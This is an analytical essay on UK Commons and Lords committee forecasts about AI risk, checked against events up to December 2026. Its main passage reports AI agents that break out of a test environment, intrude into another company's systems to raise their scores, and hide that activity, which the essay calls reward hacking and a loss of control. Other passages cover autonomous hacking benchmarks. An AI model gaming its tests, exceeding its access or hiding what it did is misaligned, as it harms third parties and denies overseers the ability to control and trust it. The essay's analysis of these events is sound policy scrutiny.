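The chair of a Commons committee presents a draft report, and members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any member who objects can propose a change and force a vote, and the minutes then record who voted which way. The science committee's minutes of 19 July 2023 cover the whole interim report in one line: "Paragraphs 1 to 124 read and agreed to."

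Aaron Bell, one of the MPs who had doubted Cohen's scenario, and Carol Monaghan, the committee's only Scottish National Party member, were absent when the committee agreed its report. Stephen Metcalfe, who had also doubted the scenario, was present and agreed to the report, which quoted Cohen without rebutting him. He could do so without changing his mind, because the report described AI only as something "some people" considered a major threat to human life.

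A united report is harder for ministers to dismiss as partisan, so members have good reason to settle their differences in private. They can often do this by attributing a disputed claim to someone else, or by recommending something that both sides want for different reasons. For example, an AI Bill could appeal both to an MP worried about extinction and to one worried about biased recruitment software. Ministers can learn from such a recommendation what members would support together, but not how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was.

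The Lords report lists no minutes in its contents. A reader could not have known from the report about the dissent that Lord Griffiths described in the debate months later. Readers also cannot tell what members thought from the amount of text, whether they count paragraphs, as Lord Strasburger did, or footnotes.

### Clifford's two years

One press quotation in the Commons interim report needs careful reading because it sounds like a prediction of mass death. In June 2023 a TalkTV presenter asked Matt Clifford, then advising the Prime Minister, for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said it was "not zero" and gave no figure. He then said that, given where he expected models to be in two years, biological weapons and cyber attacks could "kill many humans – not all humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*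 (2023).

The word "could" makes this a claim about what models would be able to do by mid-2025, not what anyone would do with them. Clifford called two years the "bullish end of the spectrum" for AI surpassing human intelligence. He later said that headlines based on the interview did not reflect his views, according to the engineering body IET.

He also made a milder forecast in the interview, quoted by The National (2023). He said that unless people began thinking about regulation and safety, they would find in two years that their systems were "very powerful indeed". This was accurate, but so vague that it was unlikely to be wrong.

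On television he had said that people could use AI "today" to launch large cyber attacks or create recipes for biological weapons. Five months later, in November, he was more cautious, telling the science committee that it was an open question whether existing models could support such attacks. He may have learned more by then, or have spoken more precisely because he had longer to answer. Either way, the committee's own hearing produced a better account of his views than the press quotation in its report.

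### How dated claims have fared

The table compares claims by committees, witnesses and the Government with events up to early December 2026. Some of the claims described AI at the time, but they matter here because readers could take them as guides to what would follow.

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI has a 2.3% chance (leading forecasters) or 8% chance (people in the field) of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2025 | Two companies' systems reached gold standard in 2025 | Failed, as far as one event can show |
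| AI is not capable of "independent decisions" (Commons science committee) | July 2023 | None | OpenAI agents broke into another company without instructions to do so | Failed |
| AI is not capable of "self-improvement" (same committee) | July 2023 | None | Companies use AI to help build its successors, but people are still involved | Partly failed |
| The most immediate security risks are familiar crimes made easier, not "qualitatively new" ones (Lords committee) | February 2024 | February 2027 | One cyber attack had no human attacker | Partly failed |
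| A new AI law is unlikely before late 2025 (Commons science committee) | July 2023 | Late 2025 | Ministers had still not introduced their promised AI Bill by October 2026 | Held |
| AGI will not arrive in 2024 or 2025 (Clifford) | November 2023 | End of 2025 | AI still had clear weaknesses in December 2025 | Held |
| Generative AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 (Government) | 2023 | 2025 | A model first completed an AISI simulated network attack in April 2026 | Held |
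| Unexpected leaps in ability are a "realistic possibility", and AI may do some of the work of building AI (Lords committee) | February 2024 | February 2027 | Both happened | Held |
| Models could help to kill many people (Clifford) | June 2023 | June 2025 | No publicly confirmed attack on that scale, which does not show what models could have done | Cannot be judged |
| A catastrophe is "not likely" (Lords committee) | February 2024 | February 2027 | None so far | Cannot be judged |
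| No existential disaster is "almost certain" (Lords committee) | February 2024 | February 2027 | None so far, with two months left | Likely to hold |
| There may be as little as five years to prepare for superintelligence (Russell, reporting colleagues) | September 2023 | September 2028 | Not due | Cannot be judged |
| Human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2030 (Yampolskiy) | December 2025 | 2030 | Not due | Cannot be judged |

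The claims that failed all underestimated AI. This does not prove that the most alarmed witnesses are right, because most of their forecasts are not due yet. In 2028 or 2030 the table might show several claims that overestimated AI.

The science committee's forecast about legislation was among its best. Rough adds that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used it by October. MPs had much more basis for forecasting legislation than for predicting what AI would do, because they know how slowly Parliament works.

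The Olympiad forecasts also deserve some caution. An event correctly given a 2.3% chance still happens about one time in 43. Mollick chose this example to show how hard AI is to predict, and a forecast that came true would have been less useful to him. Two groups misjudging one competition is still a reason to avoid narrow ranges, but it does not measure how accurate forecasters are in general.

### Whether the agents made their own decisions

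The July 2026 incident is the clearest test of the science committee's statement about independent decisions. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI's agents left their test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, entered its systems and obtained information that raised their scores. The agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that another company's AI was responsible.

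*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected the description of the agents as rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and its solution was to cheat. His view is close to the science committee's, in which people instruct a tool and use what it produces.

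Woodward was right that people had set the goal, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They chose to do that, and Rough writes that they also took steps to conceal their activity. If an employee told to pass an exam broke into the examiner's office, most people would call the burglary the employee's own decision. In that ordinary sense, the committee's statement no longer describes AI. The committee also denied in the same sentence that AI is sentient, and the incident is not evidence either way on that.

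The incident also supports part of Cohen's argument, because the agents pursued the score itself. OpenAI's account of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section on "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in ways that developers did not intend.

Booth reports that observers called the incident the first real-world loss of control of the kind researchers had long feared. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and the immediate damage was limited. Cohen's argument goes much further, ending with a system in lasting control. The incident makes the early steps of that argument more credible but does not test the last one.

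The incident also makes the Lords committee's view of near-term security look outdated. The committee had listed loss of control among the ways AI might do harm, but not among its most immediate security concerns. The police, however, were investigating a break-in that no person had planned, which is a different kind of problem from a criminal using a better tool. The committee may still prove right about the amount of damage.

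### How quickly cyber abilities changed

In early 2024, the Lords committee reported the Government's assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. Tests by AISI suggest that this was right but soon became outdated, because in April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

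The newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use it to break into a real company.

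A safety test can become outdated quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". AISI was surprised even though it has far more technical staff than any select committee and had been testing models for three years. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

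The AISI results also partly test Clifford's claim. If a model first completed a simulated attack on a weak network in April 2026, a model from June 2025 probably could not have carried out a deadly cyber attack alone. A skilled attacker using such a model might have managed more. The results do not cover biological weapons, the other danger he named.

Language models' ability to plan over the long term has also improved, though it is still limited. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that they lacked this ability, according to the UK Parliament transcript. A five-hour attack on an unfamiliar network requires a good deal of planning, but it is still a long way from the years of strategy that overcoming human resistance might take.

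### What three quiet years can show

The Lords committee's three-year forecast ends on 2 February 2027. The absence of a catastrophe before then would not prove the forecast right.

Three years without an AI catastrophe are only weak evidence for a lower estimate of the risk over a higher one. Suppose that in February 2024 one person put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 5% and another put it at 30%. The first therefore gave a 95% chance of no catastrophe, and the second gave 70%. Someone who had found the two equally credible should, after three years without a catastrophe, favour the first by only about 58 to 42.

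The same comparison is even less informative for forecasts of extinction. If the two estimates were 0.1% and 5%, survival would shift the balance between them from even to only about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower one. Nobody would be around to record that a forecast of survival had failed, so every such forecast that people can look back on will appear to have been correct.

People can learn more from near misses, but only if they hear about them. Booth quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents inside the company had "been happening for a while". No law compelled OpenAI to disclose the July attack. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A company could keep a smaller escape secret, and a committee that had forecast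 few such incidents would then seem more accurate than it was.
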